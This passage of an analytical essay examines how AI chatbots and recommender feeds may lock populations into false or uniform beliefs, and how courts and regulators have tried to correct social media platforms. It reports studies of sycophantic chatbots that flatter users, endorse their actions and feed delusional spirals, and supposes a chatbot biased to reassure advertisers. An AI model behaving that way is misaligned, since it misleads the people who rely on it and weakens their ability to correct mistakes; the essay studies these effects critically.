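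Diminishing returns to data weaken a leading company's protection from rivals, but they help the practice of data-driven persuasion survive. If a company with a tenth of the leader's data can predict people nearly as well, many companies can make money this way, and another can take over when one fails. Data-sharing remedies may even help the practice spread. Mehta's judgment requires Google to give rivals records of how people behave, and to supply search ads to rivals that want them. That may be sensible competition policy, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to stop predicting and influencing people for profit.

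Diminishing returns could also make data collection easier to reform. If old records add little, a law requiring companies to delete them would do little harm to the services people use. DuckDuckGo runs a search engine that doesn't build profiles of its users, and sells ads that match the words they type. Advertising companies would probably lose more from such a law than their users would, so they would have more reason to oppose it.

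## Could a whole population settle on false beliefs through AI feedback?

Training on user data can also carry users' beliefs into the next version of a chatbot. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her herbal supplement is safe, because none of her friends who take it has fallen ill. The company trains its next model on conversations like hers. When she asks the new version whether the supplement is safe, it says yes, and she takes this as a second opinion. But part of that opinion came from her, so she is counting her friends' experience as evidence twice.

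*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI and a whole population of users will keep reinforcing each other's beliefs until everyone is confident of something false.

### The same evidence, counted again

In their model, an AI and its N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Say the number is how many of every 1,000 people who take the supplement develop liver trouble, and the true answer is 30. In each round, every user makes a new observation, which is noisy but right on average. Each user then forms a belief by combining all their observations so far with the AI's latest answer, and the AI pools these beliefs into its next answer.

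Nobody can see how much of another agent's belief comes from observation and how much is repeated from others. Users therefore wrongly treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, and the AI wrongly treats its users' beliefs the same way.

Two numbers describe trust. λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's answer. A weight of 1 means taking the other's evidence at face value, while a weight of 0.1 means treating ten observations as if they were one. The result depends on whether this product is greater than 1:

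(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

With 100 users and both trust levels at 0.08, the product of these three numbers is 0.64, and everyone's belief approaches the true answer of 30. If both trust levels are 0.12 instead, the product is 1.44, and early errors persist no matter how much evidence arrives later.

Following a single observation shows why. At trust levels of 0.12, the AI gives the observation a weight of 0.12, and each of the 100 users gives the AI's version 0.12 of that, or 0.0144. Together the users add 1.44 observations' worth of confidence, although nobody has seen anything new. After ten trips round the loop, the original observation counts as about 123 observations. At trust levels of 0.08, the first trip adds 0.64 and the second 0.41, and the total never reaches 3.

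New evidence arrives at a steady rate, but above the threshold, recycled evidence grows exponentially. Later observations get recycled too, but they never gain as much weight as the earlier ones. At 0.12, evidence from the first five trips ends up with about 84% of the total weight, even if people keep observing forever.

The printed theorem mistakenly uses μ̂, a user's private estimate, instead of ν̂, the pooled estimate used in the proof. The theorem makes sense only for the pooled estimate, because the private estimate averages only the user's own observations and so approaches the truth whatever the AI does.

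### How wrong would they be?

The theorem implies that users above the threshold will miss the exact truth, but it doesn't give the size of the error. If each observation is typically off by 10 cases per 1,000, and the errors are independent, the 100 users in the example would typically end up only about 0.3 cases per 1,000 from the truth. They would be far too confident, but a society could tolerate an error that small.

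Errors that all users share do more damage. Suppose an early news report misleads everyone by 10 cases in the same direction during the first trip round the loop. Evidence from that trip keeps about 31% of the weight, so the users stay wrong by about 3 cases. If they counted all their evidence equally, the error would shrink to 0.2 cases after 50 trips and keep shrinking.

A change in the facts would cause similar trouble. If the manufacturer changed the recipe and made the supplement more dangerous, users would keep an estimate that had once been about right. This may be a bigger problem for collective self-correction than the original error.

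### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which beliefs were written as sentences. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum. The topics included whether population decline would be good for future generations, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by staying on the US Supreme Court after her second cancer diagnosis. The same model played an authority that read the group's beliefs and advised each person.

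On all four topics, opinions became more alike and ended near one extreme, around 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Ginsburg simulation, the group began divided, with an average near 0.5, and ended around 0.9.

The instructions may explain much of this. They told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, required them to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words, and barred them from calling the issue complex. A simulated person who concluded that Ginsburg's record was mixed would have had trouble saying so. The topics were also largely matters of opinion, and no new evidence arrived, so the simulation could show people converging on a view but couldn't show a group failing to correct a mistake.

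Language models may be poor substitutes for people. *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (2026) notes that they tend to agree too readily and avoid intense conflict. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared 391 people with simulated versions given the same backgrounds and initial opinions, and found that the models struggled to reproduce how people changed their beliefs.

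### What ChatGPT's users talked about

To get evidence from real people, the researchers analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the conversations and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. They counted diversity as high when users' concepts were spread across many distant branches. The main analysis covered "value-laden" concepts, those related to morality, politics or religion.

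| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the diversity of value-laden concepts fall over time? | It fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among people using GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Did the trend turn downwards when a new version arrived? | Yes, at all three dates on the main measure, but less consistently on others |
| Did individual heavy users become less diverse after updates? | All six tests pointed that way, but only two were statistically significant |

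The rise among GPT-3.5-turbo users doesn't fit the hypothesis well. Qiu and colleagues suggest people may have used the two models for different kinds of work, but they doubt this explains the difference in value-laden concepts.

The downturns after updates fit better, but the researchers aren't certain what caused them. A new version may refuse different requests or be better at different tasks, and either could change what people ask about, even if the model had learned nothing from earlier users. The measure also captures only topics, and people who ask about the same supplement may disagree about whether it is safe.

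### Trust, rivals and fact-checkers

The simplest version of the model assumes that trust never changes. Qiu and colleagues extended the result to trust that varies between users and changes slowly, as long as the combined feedback stays above the threshold. But users might trust the AI less if they realised it was echoing them. If trust fell from 0.12 to 0.08 after ten trips, the extra weight on that first observation would drop from the equivalent of about 120 observations to less than one within 11 more trips, so users could recover about as quickly as they got stuck.

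They could do this because everyone in the model keeps making observations and never forgets them. Real people may stop looking for evidence once a chatbot has answered their question.

The threshold may be harder to cross in practice than it seems, even for a chatbot with a billion users. For a given level of trust, the product grows with the number of users. But if the AI averages its users' beliefs instead of adding up their evidence, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the product is λ₂, however many users there are. The population then gets stuck only if people trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight.

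The model also has only one AI. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) modelled people who learn from one another and from an AI trained on their beliefs. When the AI updated too quickly, they found no choice of training weights that would reliably help a society learn across a wide range of conditions. Slower updating made this possible. Having several AIs, each learning from one community or about one topic, helped under all the conditions they considered. Replacing those AIs with one general AI made learning worse on at least one topic.

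Real chatbots come from several companies but may not provide much variety. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six models from different companies, mostly about public policy. They found no significant overall differences in how the models changed people's opinions. Asking a second model won't reveal a mistake that both models share.

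Qiu and colleagues also leave out fact-checking, which Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, include. Their basic equations imply that errors die out if:

(1 − δ) × [(1 − μ) × α + μ] < 1

Here δ is the share of errors that people catch or forget in each period, μ is the share of their information that comes from AI, and α is how much sharing and ranking multiply errors. If people get 30% of their information from AI, catch or forget 20% of errors, and α is 1.5, the left side is 1.08 and errors grow. If they caught or forgot 30% instead, the left side would be 0.95 and errors would fade.

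If people pass errors on without multiplying them, α is 1 and any amount of checking is enough. So in this version of the model, ranked feeds could do more harm than the chatbots. But Bos and Bosi also assume that people have more reason to check facts when others do, so a decline in checking could spread.

Better training might help an AI recognise evidence it has already counted. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models to distinguish new evidence from repeated reports of old evidence. After eight repetitions, the models' confidence had drifted about 90% less than that of models with ordinary training, and they still responded to new evidence. But the researchers had labelled the source of every report, whereas the woman with the supplement doesn't label her opinions and may not remember where she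 got them.

### What profit would add

The AI in Qiu and colleagues' model has nothing to sell, but their equations also show what could happen if it did. Suppose it always quotes one case per 1,000 fewer than its pooled estimate, because customers or advertisers like to hear that the supplement is safe. At trust levels of 0.08, users who would have found the right answer with an honest AI end up about 1.8 cases too low, because they absorb the bias and pass it back to the AI, which adds it again. At 0.12, their estimate eventually falls by about one case each time it passes through the AI and back, until they think the supplement is harmless.

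Low trust therefore protects people from an honest AI's random errors, but only partly from a biased AI. Training on customers' ratings could produce this bias without the company planning it, if people who take the supplement prefer reassuring answers.

Commercial pressure could also strengthen the loop. A company has reason to make its chatbot seem trustworthy, which raises λ₂, and to learn more from its users, which raises λ₁. Competition may encourage faster updates and a single general model for everyone, the combination that worries Acemoglu and colleagues.

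Flattery might help a chatbot win trust. In three experiments with 3,285 people, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them. Participants saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased.

But the demand for flattery seems to have a limit. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to be even more agreeable, and people found the second less useful and less enjoyable. Together, these results suggest that companies have little reason to make chatbots much more flattering than they are now, though they may not want chatbots to challenge people either.

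### Three ways for opinions to move

Flattery might also prevent a whole population from settling on one belief. The AI in Qiu and colleagues' model gives everyone the same answer, but a sycophantic chatbot might tell one person that the supplement is safe and another that it is poison.

AI feedback could lead even a perfectly logical user to a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a chatbot that picks whichever reply will best support the user's current belief. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial and becomes surer with every reply. The chatbot doesn't promote any particular belief, so two users who start with opposite suspicions could each become certain of their own.

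*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) makes a similar argument and reports an experiment in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. Those who saw unbiased examples found it about five times as often as those whose examples were chosen to fit their guesses.

Sycophancy can also make people less willing to admit mistakes. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In the experiments, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict.

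Ordinary chatbots may still do more good than harm. Conlon and Schwardmann gave 1,500 people decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the person's leaning than one that didn't. Yet after talking to it, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided without AI. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations.

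Only 10% of the 249 researchers surveyed had expected opinions to converge that much. Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery. The more sycophantic version removed the benefit, but it didn't push people further apart than having no chatbot.

People's choices would also move closer together if they were settling on a shared mistake. The gain in accuracy suggests that at least some of this movement was towards the truth, though these were single conversations with an AI that wasn't learning from the participants.

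In policy discussions, by contrast, Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions became slightly more spread out after people talked to AI, though the difference from a comparison group could have been due to chance. On average, opinions moved in similar directions to those in deliberative polls, where citizens study an issue and debate it with one another. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) suggests that the effect may depend on who is talking to whom, because replies written with AI reinforce agreement among like-minded people but may narrow the gap between opponents.

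### Does everyone start to sound the same?

AI might also make people's ideas more alike without making them false. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, warn that language models could standardise how people write and reason. This could make a society worse at correcting its mistakes, because the first doctor to suspect the supplement has to think differently from everyone else.

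For a widely discussed 2025 paper describing an "Artificial Hivemind", researchers repeatedly asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. They reported that the answers fell into two groups, comparing time to a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 15 newer models. About 80% of the answers mentioned a river, but the rest included pickpockets, glaciers and many other images.

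Schaeffer and colleagues also criticised the original paper's similarity test. It counted between 20% and 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas as similar, because answers to the same question share words and format. The original paper also had no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows how often people would have chosen a river. Schaeffer and colleagues could make the answers more varied by changing only the prompt, but most users probably won't do that, and 80% is still a high share of answers to choose a river.

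People's ideas could become more similar even if everyone knew the downsides. For example, a writer might get a better story by using AI, while readers get a less varied set of stories. This resembles the collective trap in social media. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) argues that incentives can encourage this similarity, and that groups need to protect their supply of independent ideas from early agreement.

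A society could also lose knowledge without agreeing on anything false. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) examines a theory that people who rely on AI will put less effort into learning, and so add less to what everyone knows. It notes that public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, has fallen by 25%. But it criticises the theory for assuming that AI can't produce general knowledge, and for depending heavily on how much effort people would give up, which nobody has measured.

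Most of these studies cover only half of the loop, the effect of AI on people. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that nobody has studied the whole loop, in which AI makes people's output more alike and then learns from that output. WildChat comes closest, but its researchers could not observe what each new model had learned from users.

### Ideas that disarm their critics

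Some researchers who study lock-in worry more about recommender systems than about chatbots. They argue that feeds could protect ideas that survive by disabling criticism. In their example, Alice slightly prefers blue to green. Her feed detects this and shows her more blue content, including more extreme and persuasive material, until she has half forgotten what green is like.

A preference for blue is harmless, but Alice's feed could also introduce her to the idea that anyone who questions her supplement is paid by the drug industry. She may then take a doctor's warning as further proof that she is right. In Qiu and colleagues' model, this would be like giving new evidence no weight, so early errors would persist even if she trusted the AI very little. The idea could also persist when the topic changes, because she could use it to dismiss the next warning too.

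The researchers are fairly confident that recommenders help create filter bubbles, where people see almost nothing that challenges their views. They are less sure that feeds favour extreme or persuasive content, and they call the evidence on polarisation inconclusive. One study they cite found that YouTube amplified extreme content but found no such effect on Reddit or Gab. They also note that companies may have fixed some problems before anyone studied them.

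Even the part they are confident about looks doubtful. X's feed shows people many posts that clash with their values, and slanted recommendations on an imitation of YouTube hardly changed people's opinions. But seeing more critics may not help Alice if she has already learned to dismiss them, and an angry critic might even strengthen her suspicion.

A better test would compare how far a feed spreads posts that answer a criticism with how far it spreads posts that attack the critic's motives. If the attacks spread further because they attract more replies, a feed could help the ideas they defend survive, even if no one at the company had heard of those ideas.

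## Can societies still correct these systems?

Correcting a commercial persuasion system takes several stages, and outsiders can date most of them. Somebody detects a harm, the public starts to pay attention, a legislature or court decides what to do, officials enforce the decision, and the harm may then shrink. A society that was losing its ability to correct these systems would take longer to complete the stages, or would stop before the last one.

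### Five years from a letter to a settlement

The fullest recent example concerns teenagers on Instagram and Facebook. In May 2021, 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, urged Facebook to abandon its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13. In September the *Wall Street Journal* published internal research that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied. Some of it suggested that Instagram made many teenage girls feel worse about their bodies. Facebook paused work on the children's version that month.

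The public reacted within weeks, but legal action took much longer. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026), states began a joint investigation in November 2021 and sued in October 2023. They announced a settlement on 26 August 2026, in the second week of the trial and nearly five years after the investigation began. The quick public reaction depended on an employee taking documents out of the company.

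Juries reached their own decisions while the states waited. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reported that a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable the next day for harming a young woman known as K.G.M. She won $6 million. A judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reported Meta's appeal in July.

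The states' settlement limits teenagers to a combined two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook and blocks access between midnight and 6 a.m. Minnesota calls the time limit a hard cap, but a parent can lift it, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Teenagers will also be able to choose a feed that is not personalised. CyberInsider reports that most of the terms last ten years, but the time limit and night block initially last only five. Blocking late-night use is probably safer than advising against it, since sleep reminders on the Chinese video service increased late-night viewing.

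Under its main deal with the states, Meta will pay between $12.2 billion and $17.1 billion. At its third-quarter rate, Meta takes in the larger amount in about 24 days. A federal judge has approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) describes a separate deal under which Meta will pay Texas more than $1 billion.

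An independent auditor will have access to Meta's raw data and internal documents, but Meta does not have to follow the auditor's recommendations. According to Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist quoted in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the states will apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential. Parents and researchers may therefore not learn whether the limits work, even if officials do.

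### A feature that every rival uses

In August 2026 the New Mexico judge, Bryan Biedscheid, added $567 million to the jury's penalty. He also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, for users under 18. Meta has no deadline for making the changes and plans to appeal. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, reasoning that the whole industry uses them and an order against Meta alone would put it at a competitive disadvantage.

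Courts face a serious obstacle because the argument for leaving a harmful feature out of any single order grows stronger as the feature becomes more common.

The states' settlement tries to get around the problem. If TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms, the daily limit on each platform drops to one hour, the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and Meta pays up to $4.9 billion more. Meta may have agreed to pay more if its competitors are restricted because it expects to lose teenagers to them otherwise. News From The States quotes Meta's legal chief, C.J. Mahoney, saying the changes had to happen across social media to have an impact. He has an interest in saying so, but the example of the two video services supports him.

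Even the full version of the settlement does not remove infinite scroll.

### Cases that end before a verdict

More than 3,000 cases over social media addiction are in a joint proceeding in California, and another 3,000 or more are in federal court. Judges can't try them all, so they choose a few as "bellwethers", or representative test cases, to show both sides what juries are likely to do. *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026) describes what has happened to some of them. In July, TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with one plaintiff, who then dropped the case against Meta. Another trial, with two teenage plaintiffs, was due to open in November, but all four companies settled first on confidential terms.

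Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, compares bellwether trials to statistical sampling and points out that the sample is useless if the cases in it settle. The California proceeding has produced one verdict, a win for the plaintiff, which is consistent with juries siding with a third of plaintiffs or with nearly all of them.

Settlements may also hide mistakes on the plaintiffs' side. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts rest on an idea of addiction that experts dispute. In December 2023 a committee of the US National Academies found that the research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. Social media could still have a real and serious effect on some teenagers. But if the states are wrong about the cause, a confidential settlement makes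 it harder for society to discover and correct the mistake.

### Preliminary findings in Brussels

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission opened a case against TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*.

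Almost two years later, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) announced a provisional conclusion that TikTok's design, including infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the recommender system, breaches the Digital Services Act. SCL's *European Commission says TikTok’s addictive design breaches DSA* reports the Commission's view that users can easily dismiss TikTok's tools for limiting their time, and that parents need time and skill to set up its controls. The Commission wants TikTok to change its basic design, for example by disabling infinite scroll, which goes further than either American remedy.

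In July 2026 the Commission reached a similar preliminary conclusion about Instagram and Facebook, and NL Times' *Addictive design* (2026) reported that Meta could face a fine of billions of euros. On 6 November the Commission turned to the content of TikTok's feed. Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports the Commission's view that the algorithm risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful material. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". Preliminary findings let a company see the file and reply before any decision. This process is fair but slow, and TikTok's users still have the feed while it continues.

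The Act is unusual in covering risks to public debate as well as to children. Most of the recent enforcement concerns children, whose protection nearly every party supports. In December 2024 the Commission opened a separate case about TikTok and the risk of interference in Romania's presidential election. That case is much more relevant to whether a society can correct itself. Nobody has yet shown that a democracy can force a change in how feeds treat political argument among adults, and in the United States constitutional protection of speech may prevent it.

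Another planned law, the Digital Fairness Act, is meant to deal with addictive design and manipulative selling across online services, including small ones. The Commission consulted the public on it between July and October 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Parliament and the member governments then have to agree on a text. The Digital Services Act took a little over three years from proposal to full application, so at the same pace the new law would take effect in early 2030.

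### Australia's ban after three months

Australia moved faster, passing a law in November 2024 that requires major platforms to take reasonable steps to stop people under 16 from holding accounts. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, and companies that don't comply can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) summarises a study published in the *British Medical Journal*. Researchers led by the University of Newcastle surveyed 408 adolescents before the ban and again three months into it. More than 85% of under-16s still used restricted platforms. About two-thirds of participants had met an age check, but many checks only asked for their age or a photo. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and up to 29% had used someone else's.

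Daily use fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose among those over 16, whom the ban doesn't cover. If something other than the ban was increasing use in both groups, the ban may have reduced use among the younger teenagers by more than the small fall they showed. With so few participants, this is only a possibility.

The country's internet regulator, eSafety, found much the same in its own study. More than eight in ten teenagers were still on social media in March, and most children aged 10 to 15 used it as often as before. Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reports that eSafety blamed the companies' ineffective age checks. eSafety also found that parents had become less aware of what their children were doing, which is a drawback of the ban if children are hiding their accounts because of it. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no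 statistically significant change in the use of AI chatbots, which some had feared would be a side effect.

Enforcement figures look much better than these. Meta says the ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts in its first year, according to iTnews' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts*. But a teenager who loses two of three accounts can still use the third. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports that the government defends the law by comparing it to minimum drinking ages. Those laws are useful even though teenagers break them. The researchers also think the full effect could take years to appear.

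Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye have all moved towards similar laws without waiting for the first country's full results. This is good evidence that politicians can still act against these companies. It is weaker evidence that they learn from experience, because they are copying a law whose results so far are poor.

### Chatbots

Rules for chatbots are newer and narrower. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. The distortion can be an effect of the system rather than its objective, so the ban can apply even if nobody intended the harm. However, a regulator would have trouble showing significant harm when an assistant persuades a shopper to buy one decent book instead of another, even if it does so a million times a day.

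California has regulated companion chatbots since January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. Consumer law in Europe and the United States also forbids companies from disguising paid promotion as neutral advice.

Most of these rules rely on disclosure, which did little to protect shoppers in the book experiment. None of the rules directly forbids flattery, and such a rule would be hard to write.

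### What the money buys

Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying the US federal government in 2025, less than it now takes in every hour. Spending on elections is larger. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules for AI over state laws. By February 2026, Meta had committed $65 million to state elections. Some of the industry's money goes to supporters of regulation. That same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

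Companies spend these sums to influence decisions, with mixed results. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although much of the industry wanted the ban. In July 2024 the Senate had passed the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 to 3. Meta lobbied on that bill, and the House let it die without a vote. But some House Republicans and civil liberties groups opposed the bill on free speech grounds, and Microsoft, Snap and X supported it, so it is unclear how much Meta's lobbying mattered.

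Political scientists have had the same difficulty. Stephen Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed about 40 studies in 2003 and found that in roughly three out of four cases, campaign contributions either had no detectable effect on how legislators voted or had the opposite of the expected effect. The evidence that money buys access is better. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group revealed that the people attending were donors, senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them.

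Access could matter most at the stages that attract the least attention. A senator who wouldn't vote against protecting children might still agree to a later start date, or to an exemption that few voters will read about.

### Who can look inside

Detection depends on access to data, which several companies have restricted. Twitter ended free access for researchers in early 2023 and offered packages that reportedly started at $42,000 a month. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to see which posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement has more data in some respects, but most newsrooms can't use it.

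European law is expanding researchers' access to platform data. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data about risks in the EU. That month the European Commission also reached a preliminary finding against TikTok over researchers' access, as Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding* notes. On 5 December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. The fine was its first under the Digital Services Act and came almost two years after it opened the case. In the United States, Meta's settlement creates a research foundation that will receive data from consenting users.

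Researchers have also become better at studying platforms without the companies' permission. They have used browser extensions to reorder hostile posts on X and to test alternative feeds on three platforms. But extensions work mainly on desktop computers, and most people use these services on their phones. Researchers also can't use extensions to see what a company has tested internally, which is the kind of evidence Haugen had to copy.

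### Fewer reporters

Societies learn about many harms from journalists, and much of the advertising that used to pay those journalists has moved elsewhere. American newspapers earned about $49 billion from advertising in 2005 and about $10 billion in 2022. Their newsrooms employed about 71,000 people in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020, according to the Pew Research Center.

Ranked feeds and ad auctions did not cause all of the decline in newspapers. Craigslist, a classified advertising website with no personalised feed, took billions of dollars from newspapers before Facebook sold many ads. The decline's effect on correction is easier to measure than its cause. Pengjie Gao and colleagues found that when a local newspaper closed, the local government's borrowing costs rose by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points, apparently because lenders trusted officials less when no reporter was watching them. On a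 loan of $100 million, that is $50,000 to $110,000 a year.

Readers are also becoming harder for publishers to reach. Pew found in 2025 that Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when they saw an AI summary, and in 15% when they didn't. A publisher can lose income this way even when the summary is accurate and based on the publisher's own reporting.

A platform can affect what people in a country notice. In August 2023 Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada to avoid paying publishers under a new law. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms, and that only 22% of Canadians knew about the block.

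### Politicians who need the platforms

Candidates use the same systems they may have to regulate. American campaigns and political groups spent at least $1.9 billion on online advertising in the 2024 elections, most of it with Google and Meta. A politician whose donations and volunteers come through a feed has a reason to avoid annoying its owner, even if the owner never asks for anything.

Neither dependence on TikTok nor pressure from its users stopped American politicians from acting against it in 2024. President Biden's campaign joined the app in February, and in April he signed a law that would ban it unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. Before a House committee voted on the bill, TikTok sent users notifications urging them to call Congress. Their calls swamped the phone lines, but the committee approved the bill 50 to 0.

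The TikTok ban was due to begin on 19 January 2025, but President Trump, who credited the app with helping him win young voters, repeatedly postponed enforcement until a new joint venture took over the American service a year later. Gratitude may have influenced him, but so may trade negotiations with China. Congress had acted over national security, not over how TikTok's feed persuades people, so the case is better evidence about political dependence than about regulating persuasion.

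### Fifty-five years of cigarettes

Tobacco is the usual comparison for an industry that harmed the public and resisted correction. In 1950, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, published large studies linking smoking to lung cancer. American cigarette companies met in December 1953 to plan a response. The next month, they questioned the evidence and promised to support research in an advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers. An internal memo from 1969 described the strategy with the words "Doubt is our product".

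| Step in the United States | Cigarettes | Young people and social media |
|---|---|---|
| Research that started the main dispute | 1950 | 2021 |
| Warning from the Surgeon General | January 1964 | May 2023 |
| States begin suing companies | 1994 | 2022 |
| Largest national settlement | November 1998 | August 2026 |
| Use falls by half | about 2005 | not so far |

Congress required warnings on cigarette packets from 1966 and banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 21% in 2005 and 12% in 2022. An official warning came 14 years after the 1950 studies, the broadcasting ban 21 years after them and the settlement 48 years after them. Smoking took about 55 years from those studies to halve.

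By these dates, society has responded to social media about ten times as fast as it did to tobacco, taking five years from Haugen's leak to a national settlement. This comparison overstates the progress, because feeds had been ranking posts for more than a decade before 2021 and a settlement does not mean that harm has fallen. But improvement can also come before the final legal step, as it did with tobacco. Smoking had already fallen to about 24% by 1998, mostly because of public information, taxes and changing social norms.

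That part of the tobacco story may be the hardest to repeat. Cigarette companies influenced the press, and a 1992 study of 99 American magazines found that those with cigarette advertisements were less likely to cover the dangers of smoking. But the companies did not choose which articles each reader saw. Online platforms now run many of the channels where people argue about them. In May 2023, when Brazil's lower house was about to vote on a bill to regulate platforms, Google put a link under its search box to an article criticising the bill. The government ordered changes and the vote was postponed, though the bill's supporters may already have lacked a majority.

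Tobacco companies also deceived people deliberately, as a federal judge ruled in 2006. A feed could hinder its own correction without anyone planning it, just by showing a dull article about ranking formulas to few people. The contrast is less clear for Meta, since the New Mexico jury found that it had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. Deliberate deception does leave evidence, such as the memos that helped to defeat the tobacco companies, but an unintended effect might leave no such memos.

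The effects of feeds are also harder to study than those of smoking. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer many times, and a cigarette from 1960 is much like one from 1950, so researchers could measure the harm by following smokers for decades. But a feed may change several times during a single study.

### Signs that correction is weakening

No single delay proves much, because careful courts are slow and some complaints are wrong. A trend across several measures would be more convincing. People could track these:

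- **The time from opening a case to a final decision.** The Commission took almost 24 months over X, and it was still issuing findings about TikTok after 32. The American monopoly case against Meta took almost five years to reach a first judgment. Correction is weakening if similar cases take longer each time, especially if companies replace their systems before the decision arrives.
- **Who detects the problem.** It is a bad sign if harms come to light only when employees leak documents, and if fewer outside teams can measure a feed or chatbot without its owner's permission.
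- **Whether results become public.** Meta's auditor and the new research foundation could produce the best data yet on teenagers and feeds. If nothing has appeared by 2029, the public will have little to go on when the first time limits expire two years later.
- **Laws that change nothing they were meant to change.** Three months was too soon to judge Australia. If more than 80% of under-16s are still on restricted platforms after several years and real penalties, the law will have failed.
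- **What happens after a failure.** A government that publishes bad results and rewrites its law is still correcting itself. One that stops running the survey is not.

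## Would the result be irrecoverable?

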